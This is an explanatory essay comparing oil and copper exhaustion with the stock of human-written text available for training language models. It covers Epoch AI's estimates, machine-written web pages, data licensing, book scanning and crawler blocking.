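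Crude oil reached $136 a barrel in early October, then fell to about $93 by mid-November, $22 above its pre-war price, according to The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026). TASS reports that the IEA believes prices rose less than the size of the disruption would suggest because plenty of oil was in storage, Gulf exporters found other routes and other regions supplied more. In March, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency reserves, and about 330 million had reached the market by November, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026). Commercial and government stocks together fell by 462 million barrels, about a sixth of the lost output.

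Buyers absorbed much of the rest by using less oil. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports the IEA's November forecast that demand would average 102.3 million barrels a day for the year, down 2.7 million from 2025. The fall was steepest in the second quarter, at 5 million. Supply was expected to fall by 4.8 million barrels a day over the year. The IEA's figures imply that the surplus left over from 2025 covered 1.3 million of this and storage covered 0.8 million, so lower demand accounted for the remaining 2.7 million, or 56%.

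Some of those buyers had found substitutes, but others went without. The shortages were worst in raw materials for plastics and in liquefied petroleum gas, which many households use for cooking. The IEA expects demand to recover by 2 million barrels a day in 2027, with these products accounting for almost 80% of the increase. It expects much less growth in road fuels, because high prices are encouraging drivers to buy electric or more efficient cars. The closure also interrupted supplies of fertilizer, which Gulf factories make from natural gas using Haber's process. That process had freed farmers from dependence on nitrate from Chile's desert, but some had come to rely on fertilizer shipped through the strait.

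The World Energy Outlook, published on 19 November, projects that oil demand in 2035 would be 97 million barrels a day if governments respond to the Iran war with extra measures to promote electricity, efficiency and other fuels, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). Under the policies governments have already set out, demand would be 4.4 million barrels a day higher, at just over 101 million. The reduction of a little over 4% depends on measures that governments may never take.

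Fatih Birol said that he saw no "credible pathway" back to the way the energy world was before. That is hard to reconcile with his agency's projections. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, notes that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year's. Daily Sabah reports that the middle scenario has oil demand peaking around 2030 and then declining slowly. On these figures, the effect by 2035 would be smaller than the 10% fall that followed the Iranian Revolution, though the earlier fall was in actual consumption and the 2035 effect is a difference between two projections.

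Countries could reduce their dependence on the Strait of Hormuz much more than their dependence on oil. If shipping remains risky for years, the volume that needs to pass through the strait could fall from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035, according to News' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Even in the lower-demand case, world consumption in 2035 is only about 8 million barrels a day below its 2025 level, so new pipelines and other suppliers would have to account for most of the 18 million barrel drop in Hormuz traffic. The Middle East would still export more oil than any other region.

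## How does text differ from oil and ore?

Developers can all train on the same pages, so one that trains on less text leaves nothing extra for its rivals, whereas a driver who bought less petrol during the Gulf disruption of 2026 left more for everyone else.

### Training does not use text up

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Oil and copper ore are rival, but data is non-rival because any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images at once without using them up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of an economy around this property.

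In the simplest version of the model, a firm's output is its labour multiplied by D^η, where D is the amount of data the firm can use and η measures how much data matters. Suppose that ten firms each collect one unit of equally useful data and that η is 0.1. D is 1 for each firm if they keep their data to themselves and 10 if they share it, so sharing raises every firm's output by about 26% with no extra labour. If each firm had a barrel of oil instead, pooling the barrels would still leave only one per firm.

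Training on text does not use it up, so exhaustion means something different for text than for oil. Oil forecasters compare everything that people have ever burned with the total resource, while text forecasters compare the stock with the largest collection that any one developer wants. Suppose the stock is 100 trillion tokens and ten developers each train on 10 trillion tokens a year. If training destroyed text, the stock would be gone after one year. Instead, all ten could use the same 10 trillion tokens every year indefinitely, and they would run short only when one of them wanted more than 100 trillion for a single model. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised with figures for 2024) therefore treats text as exhausted when a single training run uses the full stock.

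A shortage of text is therefore less likely than a shortage of oil would be given the same figures, and it would be milder. After an oil peak, output falls and some buyers go without. A developer who has reached the limit of useful text can still train next year's model on all of it, but can't move to a larger collection. Lower demand eased the oil shortage in 2026, but it cannot ease a shortage of text, because the remaining developers would have no more human text than before even if half of all developers stopped using it.

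### Duplicates

The value of a page of text depends on what else is in the collection, whereas every barrel of a given grade of crude is worth the same to a refinery. If 300 newspapers reprint the same news-agency report, the page count rises by 300, but a model learns almost nothing from 299 of those pages. Developers usually remove such duplicates, and Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that this improves models. As The Decoder pointed out when reporting Sutskever's talk, data files can be copied, unlike oil, but copying does not multiply the knowledge in them.

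Most overlap between pages is partial. Suppose a subject has 1,000 facts worth learning and each article covers a random 100 of them. Ten articles would together cover about 650 facts, 20 would cover about 880, and 40 about 985. The second 20 articles contain as many tokens as the first 20 but add only a little over 100 facts. This example exaggerates the waste, since a model often has to encounter a fact several times to learn it.

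Because text is redundant, a shortage is more likely than one would estimate from token counts. Counts can also understate the value of rare text, because a model may learn more from a thousand pages in a language that is rare on the web than from a million extra pages of English product reviews.

### The yearly inflow

People add new text far faster than oil fields refill. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, including private messages and posts on closed platforms, or 6% to 16% of the roughly 3,100 trillion they estimated for the whole web. They expected the part that search engines index to grow by 0% to 10% a year. Common Crawl appears to grow faster, adding 3 to 5 billion pages a month to an archive of more than 300 billion, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). But some of these are probably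 old pages that the crawler has revisited or only just found.

Pages also disappear from the web, at a rate of between 2% and 16% a year according to published estimates. A developer that saved copies still has them, so its collection can keep growing even if the web does not. A newcomer has to start with what is still online.

A renewable supply can still grow too slowly to meet demand. A developer with ten times as much compute wants about 3.2 times as many tokens if it scales the model and the dataset equally. If it already uses the whole stock of text, and that stock grows by 5% a year, it will wait about 24 years for that many tokens. At 10% growth, it will wait about 12. Developers had been enlarging their datasets about 2.4-fold every year. Training doesn't use up the old text, though, so it remains useful during the wait.

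The inflow therefore makes a shortage less likely, but not by much unless demand slows. The inflow could also shrink. OpenMined argues that chatbots reduce visits to the websites their answers draw on, because users get the answer without clicking through. Sites that depend on advertising then have less reason to publish. The products of training may therefore discourage people from writing more, even though training does not use up the old text. OpenMined gives no figures for this effect.

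### Machine-written pages

Language models now write some of the new text, and researchers estimate how much by running pages through detectors. Some detectors, such as Pangram, learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to language models, because models tend to write predictably. Detectors wrongly flag some human writing and miss some machine writing.

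Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) gives the highest published figure. Ahrefs sells marketing software and used its own detector, which it was about to offer to customers. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Pangram detector on English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and averages the results of three detectors.

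Two other studies use Common Crawl. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran a free version of the detector Pangram on 490,000 English pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added Binoculars for pages containing English, and corrected the results for both detectors' errors. It measured false positives on pages from before 2022, where almost every flag must be a mistake, and misses on texts known to be machine-written.

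| Study | Pages measured | Share with machine writing | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs | New English pages, April 2025 | 74% some, 2.5% entirely | Not given | Not given |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | About 35% | None in a small test | None in a small test |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% mostly machine-written | 1.4% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 2.0% |
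| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | About 1% | Not given |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, old and new, August 2026 | 24% after correction | 4.5% on English-only pages, 28.5% on bilingual pages | 27% for English, 64% for other languages |

The error rates in the last row are for the free version of Pangram, before correction.

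Ahrefs' two figures differ greatly because one counts any page with some machine writing and the other counts only pages written entirely by machine. The remaining studies suggest that models wrote or substantially edited between a third and a half of new English pages in 2025 and early 2026. The higher figure is for articles, which marketers have a particular reason to produce cheaply. Pew's figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random sample.

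The low error rates also come from fairly easy tests. Dolezal and colleagues used 20 human-written and 20 machine-written samples at each length, and Graphite did not test machine drafts that a person had rewritten. Visokay and colleagues tried a newer commercial version of Pangram on more varied texts, and their results imply that it missed about 13% of the machine-written ones.

Estimates for the whole web, old pages included, disagree much more. Pew's researchers flagged 10% of English pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. A standard correction for detector errors is

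true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where f is the false-positive rate and s is the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches. With f at 1% and s at 72.5%, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the total. If nearly all the pages that Pew flagged were longer than that, the corrected share rises to about 22%. The other 11 points may come from the different scores at which the two teams counted a page as machine-written, or from how they separated the main text from menus and other clutter. The true share is therefore much less certain than the range of 22.9% to 24.4% that Visokay and colleagues give for pages in all languages.

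None of these figures shows that people are writing less. If people publish as many pages as before and machines publish an equal number, the machine share is 50% and the human inflow is unchanged. But developers then have to separate the human pages from the machine-written ones. If half of a batch of new English pages is machine-written, a detector that wrongly flags 1.8% of human pages and misses 2% of machine-written pages would leave a collection that was 2% machine-written. Visokay and colleagues found that the free detector wrongly flagged 4.5% and missed 27.5%. At those rates, 22% of the remaining pages would be machine-written.

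Machine writing makes a shortage of human text somewhat more likely because it makes new pages harder to use. It also adds redundancy. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written or machine-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, though both groups were very varied. The pages that developers probably want most are less affected. Visokay and colleagues estimate the machine-written share at about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. Copies of pages that developers saved before ChatGPT's release contain almost no machine writing.

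### Owners and prices

Most owners of oil are companies or governments that want to sell it. Many people who write online never meant to sell anything, and a publisher may refuse to license its archive because a chatbot trained on it could draw away readers. Jones and Tonetti's model predicts that firms may hoard their data in this way, for fear that a buyer will use it to displace them, even when society would gain from wider use. Data is also easier to keep from others than ideas, because its owner can encrypt it, whereas engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

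Hoarding makes a shortage more likely for each developer, even if text is plentiful overall. Jones and Tonetti would give the rights to the consumers whose activity generates the data. Consumers have no business to protect, so they would sell to every interested firm unless they valued their privacy more. For text, developers would then buy from the people who write posts instead of from the platforms that host them.

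Text also lacks a public price. An oil company can use the price of a barrel to work out whether a new well would be profitable. Each licence for text covers a different collection on different terms, and Outsell says that many of the larger content providers do not, or cannot, discuss their deals. Buyers also struggle to value text. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. A seller of text can offer a sample, but a developer may have to train on the whole collection to learn how much it helps.

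High oil prices drew hundreds of companies into drilling for tight oil. A library deciding whether to digitise its archive has no comparable price to guide it, so the supply of text will probably grow more slowly in response to a shortage, and the shortage is more likely to last.

The cost of hiring people to write puts a rough ceiling on what developers would pay for ordinary prose. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people, each writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If their wages came to $300 billion, a million tokens would cost about $3,400, and a dataset of 10 trillion tokens about $34 billion. Hired writing is a backstop in Nordhaus's sense, but Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could afford it for general pretraining.

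### What counts as good text

The amount of copper in a ton of ore does not depend on how a company plans to extract it. Text has no comparable property that a developer can measure in advance. Villalobos and colleagues found no generally accepted measure of text quality, so they call one dataset better than another if a model trained on it performs better, given similar amounts of text. Quality in this sense depends on the model, the training method and the tasks its developer cares about.

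Views about quality have changed as methods improved. In 2023 experiments, carefully filtered web text could outperform hand-picked collections, even though books and encyclopaedias seem better than ordinary web pages. In another experiment, a mixed dataset worked much better when web pages made up 40% to 70% of it. A page that developers reject today may become useful with a better filter, much as poor ore becomes profitable with a cheaper process.

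Developers can apply a better way of selecting or learning from text to everything they have ever collected, whereas a better way of recovering oil cannot bring back oil that people have already burned. The 12-fold gain in efficiency that Patel and Han measured from newer text collections probably came partly from better selection among pages that already existed. Being able to reuse old text makes a shortage less likely, but it also makes any estimate of the useful stock provisional. A revision could go either way, since a new method might show that pages developers now value add little to the rest.

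### Fossil fuel or wind?

Sutskever's comparison with fossil fuel fits the web's origin and slow growth, but it is misleading about what happens when the resource is used. Burning oil leaves less for the next generation, whereas future developers will still have today's text, as long as its owners permit its use and someone has kept a copy.

Logue's comparison with wind allows for the inflow of new text, and for the fact that using text does not deplete it. But today's wind power is as useful as yesterday's, whereas a new article often repeats old ones and may well come from a machine. Logue's supply also depends on the terms of publishers who expect payment, while nobody owns the wind. He doesn't mention one advantage text has over wind, which is that it accumulates, so developers can still train on old articles.

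## Has the usable stock of text grown as reserves did?

Estimates of the usable stock of text have grown much faster than the world's reserves of oil or copper. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, estimated the stock at about 11 trillion tokens. Two years later they estimated it at about 300 trillion, but very little of the increase was new text.

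### How Epoch AI counted the web

The 2024 estimate of the raw stock is the number of pages in Google's index, multiplied by the average bytes of text per page and the number of tokens per byte.

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so the team inferred it from word counts. Suppose a word appears on one in every 1,000 pages of a representative sample, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it. The index should then hold about 250 billion pages. They did this with 100 words, using a public collection of cleaned web pages as the sample. The median result was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of text and a token takes up about four bytes, so

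250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published figure is 510 trillion tokens (130 to 2,100 trillion) because the team ran the whole range of each input through a simulation and reported the median. The same arithmetic for the 75 billion distinct addresses in Common Crawl gives 130 trillion tokens (100 to 260 trillion). For the whole web, including closed platforms and private messages, the team multiplied the number of internet users over the years by the text a typical user produces, and got 3,100 trillion (1,900 to 5,200 trillion).

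The page count is the weakest input. The team took it from Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page, so using the search page would have roughly halved the total. The sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but in one survey English made up only 20% of web content. If the survey is right, the web could be 2.25 times as large as the team estimated.

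*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion tokens, which fits their figure fairly well.

### Why 400 trillion in one place and 300 trillion in another

Much of the raw text consists of menus, advertisements, spam and copies. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models worse. They also assumed that training on the same text several times is worth as much as having three to five times more text. With values near the middle of both ranges,

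510 trillion × 20% × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

This is the effective stock given in the paper. The distinct text behind it is only about 100 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's summary of the same paper gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion, and doesn't explain the difference from the paper's 400 trillion. The most likely reason is that the figures are for different dates. The paper's figure is for the stock when the largest datasets catch up with it, which the team expected in 2028. A stock of 300 trillion in 2024 would reach 400 trillion by then if it grew 7.5% a year, within the 0% to 10% the team allowed for the indexed web. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Keeping 15% of the raw text instead of 20% would also reduce 400 trillion to 300 trillion.

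### A larger reserve from the same resource

The 2022 version of the paper used a different method for high-quality text. The team found that about half of each of three well-known training collections was selected web content, and the rest was mostly books, scientific papers, news and code. They estimated how many words of digitised books, papers and public code existed, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of any good collection, and scaled up to a total of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens.

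The method held the mix of web text, books, papers and code in training data fixed at the proportions then in use. It therefore counted good web text only in proportion to the books, papers and code available, even if much more of it existed.

The table compares the two versions, with the 2022 figures converted from words to tokens. The ranges are the team's 90% or 95% intervals.

| Stock, in trillions of tokens | 2022 version | 2024 version |
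|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 120 (56 to 355) | 130 (100 to 260) |
| Indexed web | 280 (65 to 8,200) | 510 (130 to 2,100) |
| All text by internet users | 2,500 (810 to 7,900) | 3,100 (1,900 to 5,200) |
| Usable for training | 11 (6 to 21) | 300 (100 to 1,000) |

None of the estimates of how much text exists doubled, while the usable amount rose 27-fold. In geologists' terms, the resource stayed roughly the same and the reserve grew. The estimate of recoverable oil in the Bakken rose by a similar factor, but that increase took 13 years.

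Epoch AI attributes the increase to two findings from 2023. The first was that filtered web text worked well for training, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The second was that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it another two to five times. Together these factors raise 11 trillion tokens to between 110 and 280 trillion, slightly short of the published 300 trillion.

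Better filtering is like a cheaper way of processing ore, and repeating text is like recovering more oil from a reservoir already in production. Neither gain can be repeated many more times. If developers already keep 20% of the indexed web, perfect filtering could increase that at most fivefold, and much of the remainder is menus and spam. In the 2023 experiments, four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes soon faded.

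### Did high-quality text run out by 2026?

In the abstract of the 2022 version, the team expected the stock of high-quality language data to run out "likely before 2026". Their central estimate was mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025, and they wrote that exhaustion before 2027 was almost certain if trends continued.

The team's test was whether a training set had grown as large as the stock of text, and by that test the forecast came true almost on schedule. In spring 2024, Meta said it had trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to Fortune (2024), more than the 11 trillion the team had thought existed.

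But developers did not run out of good text. The most advanced models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, by the Dwarkesh Podcast's estimate. Copper miners similarly dug up the entire 1970 reserve and kept mining. The forecast was right about how quickly developers would want more text but badly underestimated how much they could use, which was the point that mattered to most readers.

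The team had partly foreseen this. Their list of reasons they might be wrong included better ways of extracting high-quality data from low-quality sources, such as automatic measures of quality, which is roughly what happened. The list did not include repeated passes over the same data.

Others kept repeating the forecast after Epoch had begun to doubt it. In April 2024, Stanford's annual AI Index cited Epoch's work and said that companies could run out of text within months. Semafor reported the same week that Epoch was already revising its estimate and thought enough public text remained for another five or six years. By June, PBS reported, Epoch expected public text to run out in two to eight years.

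In May 2026, Villalobos and colleagues' page on Epoch AI's website still listed their 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens. That estimate predates much of the growth in machine-written pages, which developers now also have to filter out.

### What better extraction yields

Open datasets allow a rough check on the 300 trillion, since their makers publish how much text remained after each step. FineWeb, a collection of English pages that Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl in 2024, has over 15 trillion tokens, according to *ExPe* (2025), a paper whose models were trained on part of it. If English makes up 45% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens, FineWeb contains about a quarter of the English text, which is within the assumed 10% to 40%.

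However, FineWeb was deduplicated within each monthly crawl but not between crawls, so an unchanged page can appear many times. For Nemotron-CC, released in December 2024, NVIDIA removed duplicates across the whole archive, which left 4.4 trillion tokens of original English text. Scaling each dataset up to all languages, then to the whole indexed web, and allowing four training passes gives about 520 trillion tokens from FineWeb and about 150 trillion from Nemotron-CC. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion lies between the two. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the amount of distinct text, and it is only about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

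Nemotron-CC also shows how much the usable stock depends on the quality cut-off. It criticizes two popular datasets for discarding about 90% of their text to achieve high test scores, which left too little for long training runs. Its less strict filtering kept four times as much distinct text as one of those datasets.

PDFs are one of the larger new sources of text. Developers used to skip them because their text is hard to extract in the right order, and some are only pictures of pages. In September 2025 Hugging Face released FinePDFs, with about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents. The documents average about 6,300 tokens each, compared with roughly 640 for a cleaned web page in the sample Villalobos and colleagues examined. Long documents are valuable because a model can learn from them how distant parts of an argument connect.

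Scanned books and speech have yielded much less so far. Harvard's library released 983,000 scanned public-domain volumes in June 2025, containing 242 billion tokens. The 2022 version of the paper estimated that people upload between 130 billion and 1.3 trillion spoken words a year to YouTube, or up to 1.6 trillion tokens, assuming 9,000 words an hour. NVIDIA's Granary, a speech collection released in 2025, has about a million hours, or only 11 billion tokens at that rate.

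| Source of text | Dataset | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | FineWeb | 15 |
| English web pages, duplicates removed throughout | Nemotron-CC | 4.4 |
| PDFs | FinePDFs | 3 |
| Scanned books | Harvard's public-domain volumes | 0.24 |
| Speech | Granary, at 9,000 words an hour | 0.01 |

Even text already chosen for its quality shrinks in processing. *The German Commons* (2025) started with 305 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, and filtering left 155 billion. German Wikiquote kept more than 91% of its tokens, while a digitised series of polytechnic journals kept 60%.

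Better extraction has therefore added real text, but of these newer sources, only PDFs have so far yielded an amount approaching the scale of the web. None of them has brought an increase comparable to the one from 11 to 300 trillion.

### What developers get for higher prices

Developers now pay for text that they once took for free or ignored, as Ferguson and Levin expected. Prices vary enormously. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit contains about 600 billion tokens, so Google pays about $100 per million tokens a year. HarperCollins reportedly offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so the company would pay about $40,000 per million tokens.

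That price is more than ten times the cost of hiring people to write a million tokens of ordinary prose, about $3,400 by the previous section's calculation. Developers will pay it only for books that teach a model something ordinary prose doesn't, so licences at this price are unlikely to supply text in bulk.

Buying the physical book is far cheaper. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw them away. Literary Hub quotes a proposal to Anthropic's suppliers for scanning between 500,000 and two million books in six months. At 125,000 tokens each, these books would contain 60 to 250 billion tokens. If buying and scanning a secondhand copy cost $20, a million tokens would cost $160.

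The law encouraged this approach. In 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading them from pirate sites was illegal. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, according to Publishers Weekly (2026). The settlement covered nearly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each, far more than a secondhand copy costs.

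Other buyers have followed. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* describes how reporters hid a tracking device in a book and traced it to an Amazon facility in Las Vegas that scans and destroys books for training data. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company 2077AI asked an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem for a quote on 3,001 titles, including shipping to China. Most were academic books published in 2020 and 2021. The company did not say why it wanted them, and the bookseller ignored the message.

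Sellers have begun to respond too. According to Publishers Weekly, the book wholesaler Ingram told publishers in January 2026 that AI companies were increasingly buying print copies to scan, and it offered not to sell the publishers' books to those companies. This may slow purchases of new titles, but publishers have little control over copies that readers already own and can resell.

The supply of books is limited. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million distinct books. At 125,000 tokens each, they would contain about 16 trillion tokens. Training on them four times would bring the total to 65 trillion, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock. At $20 a copy they would cost $2.6 billion, which the largest developers could afford, but many exist only in a few libraries that would not let anyone cut them up for scanning.

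Hired writing has no such limit. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million writers could produce 70 trillion words a year. That is about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the distinct text behind their 2024 estimate. But the calculation assumes that the writers take no days off, and allowing for weekends and holidays reduces the total to about 48 trillion words. The supply of text therefore responds to price much as the supply of oil did before fracking. Small additions are available at moderate cost, and a very large one is possible, but nobody has found it worth paying for.

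### Private messages, company files and archives

Closed platforms and private messages contain more text than the indexed web. To estimate the platforms' total, Villalobos and colleagues divided the amount of text on each of a few large sites by that site's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, which gives a total of about 3,000 trillion. The same calculation for Reddit gives 140 trillion. They used an average of 760 trillion, but because the estimates differ by a factor of 20, it indicates only the rough scale.

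The messaging estimate starts from 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps. It converts the average length in a sample of WhatsApp messages, 5.66 words, to 4.5 tokens, giving 165 trillion tokens a year. This seems to multiply by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives about seven tokens per message and a yearly total closer to 260 trillion. Email might add another 625 trillion a year if a tenth of all emails are unique.

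Very little of the text on messaging apps and social media is available for training. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even Meta cannot read them. Meta can train on what people post publicly, and in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop it from using adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. But its rivals cannot use those posts without Meta's agreement. A platform's text is therefore a reserve only for the platform's owner, much as oil in a state-owned field is a reserve for the state but not for foreign producers.

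The text is also poor in quality. By the same estimates, the average Twitter post has about seven tokens and the average Facebook comment has 26. A model can learn from such short texts how people talk to each other, but hardly anything about how to sustain an argument over several pages.

Company files are probably better written and even harder to measure. If 500 million office workers each wrote 1,000 words on 250 days a year, they would produce about 156 trillion tokens a year. Much of that would be routine, and firms are likely to keep the valuable part private. A firm may let a developer adapt a model to its own files, but this doesn't add to the stock that everyone else trains on.

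Archives contain less text than their size suggests. About nine in ten objects at the Smithsonian, one of Ferguson and Levin's two examples, are natural history specimens, such as insects and fossils. The UK National Archives, their other example, holds mostly documents. If it fills 200 kilometres of shelves, with 8,000 pages to the metre and 300 words to the page, it holds about 600 billion tokens. Scanning all of it would produce text equal to 4% of Llama 3's training set. Much of it is handwritten, which makes transcription errors more likely.

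### Is the unused supply "orders of magnitude larger"?

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. When Ferguson and Levin wrote in August 2024, the largest training set that a major developer had disclosed was 15 trillion tokens. Their claim therefore requires at least 100 times as much usable text, or 1,500 trillion tokens. The table compares several totals with Llama 3's training set.

| Text counted | Trillions of tokens | Multiple of Llama 3's training set |
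|---|---|---|
| Everything people have put online, messages included | 3,100 | 207 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 34 |
| Indexed web, keeping 20% | 102 | 7 |
| All distinct printed books | 16 | 1 |
| Openly licensed text in Common Corpus | 2 | 0.1 |

They were right if all text counts, regardless of quality or access. But Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens had already been filtered, so the fair comparison is with filtered text, which was only about seven times as large. Adding all private text, also filtered down to a fifth, would raise the multiple to about 40, still short of two orders of magnitude. The strictest legal standard leaves almost nothing extra. Common Corpus, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes as a 2-trillion-token collection free of proprietary data, is smaller than a single large training set.

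The claim is stronger if it covers more than text, since video and movements that nobody records yet could easily exceed existing text by orders of magnitude. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that recording every phone call, message and meeting worldwide might yield 10,000 trillion words, but they added that this was far outside what the public would accept.

The supply of lower-grade text for pretraining is large, but privacy law, encryption and competing owners restrict access to it. A higher price can persuade some owners to sell, but it has much less effect on the supply of private messages, because the people who wrote them are not offering them for sale.

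### Sites that block crawlers

Some of the text that developers could once collect freely is now closed to them. Most websites use a file called robots.txt to set which pages crawlers, the programs that copy pages, may visit. In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined 14,000 sites behind three popular datasets. In about a year, sites had used robots.txt to fully close off at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service forbade crawling for 45% of C4.

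Restrictions have increased since then, especially on reputable sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among sites known for misinformation, the share was about 9%. Developers that obey these restrictions therefore lose high-quality text faster than text overall, so a token count understates the loss.

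A robots.txt file is only a request, and some crawlers ignore it. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and let site owners charge crawlers for each visit. A block is harder for crawlers to get around, and charging per visit lets small sites sell access to text that would never have justified negotiating a licence.

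American courts have so far given owners limited help. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms of use did not prohibit the company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. In December 2025 another judge rejected Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt, because the file does not block access. On copyright, Judge Alsup's ruling favoured developers, but because Anthropic settled, no higher court reviewed it. Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria sided with Meta over its use of books but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because models could flood the market with competing works.

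The same notices have more force under European law, where they can determine whether copying a page is legal. A 2019 directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form.

If developers had to respect every restriction, including terms of service, and C4 were typical of the web, the effective stock would fall from 300 trillion tokens to about 165 trillion. In practice, established developers would lose less because they already hold copies of pages that have since been restricted.

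## How much time does a larger stock of text buy?

If datasets kept growing at the rate they did until 2024, doubling the stock of usable text would give developers less than ten extra months. Doubling the 1970 copper reserve would have delayed the exhaustion date in *The Limits to Growth* by about ten years. Most of the difference is because demand for text grows faster than demand for copper did.

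### Copper, which runs down

The formula applied earlier to oil comes from adding up yearly use, which starts at C and grows continuously at a rate r, until the total equals the stock, S. The number of years this takes is

T = ln(1 + rS/C) / r

*The Limits to Growth* printed this formula under its table of reserves, in slightly different notation. The table's copper row has a 36-year supply at constant use and projected growth of 4.6% a year. So S/C is 36, rS/C is 1.66, and

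T = ln(2.66) / 0.046 ≈ 21 years.

With five times the reserves, S/C is 180 and T is ln(9.28)/0.046, or about 48 years, so the copper lasts only a little more than twice as long. Both results match the book's.

Demand was lower than the book projected. Mine output in 1970 was below the level that a 36-year supply implies, and it grew by only about 2.6% a year up to 1999. Even without additions, the 1970 reserve would have lasted until about 2004 instead of 1991.

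### Text, which does not

Because training leaves text intact, what matters is when the largest dataset, D, grows as large as the effective stock, S. If that dataset grows by a factor g every year, the time is

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

From about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that g was 2.4. With Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens as D and the paper's 400 trillion as S,

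t = ln(400/15) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.7 years,

which means early 2028. The paper's median is also 2028.

Doubling the stock adds ln(2)/ln(2.4), or 0.8 years, whatever its original size. A tenfold increase adds 2.6 years. Between 2022 and 2024 the team raised its estimate of usable text 27-fold, which by this formula adds just under four years. Its central date for exhaustion did move from mid-2024 to 2028. Hubbert's extra 50 billion barrels had a similarly small effect on his peak date.

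In both formulas, when the stock is large, each doubling adds a nearly fixed amount of time. For copper, with demand growing 4.6% a year, that is about 15 years. Demand for text was growing about 19 times as fast, so a doubling added about a nineteenth as much time.

Fast growth also reduces the benefit of reusing text. If Llama 3's developer had been the only one and training had destroyed the text, the copper formula would give 3.6 years, only about five weeks less than with reuse. When each year's dataset is 2.4 times the last one, the final year's dataset is larger than all the earlier ones combined. Reuse matters mainly because many developers can train on the same text.

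### The forecast of 2026 to 2032

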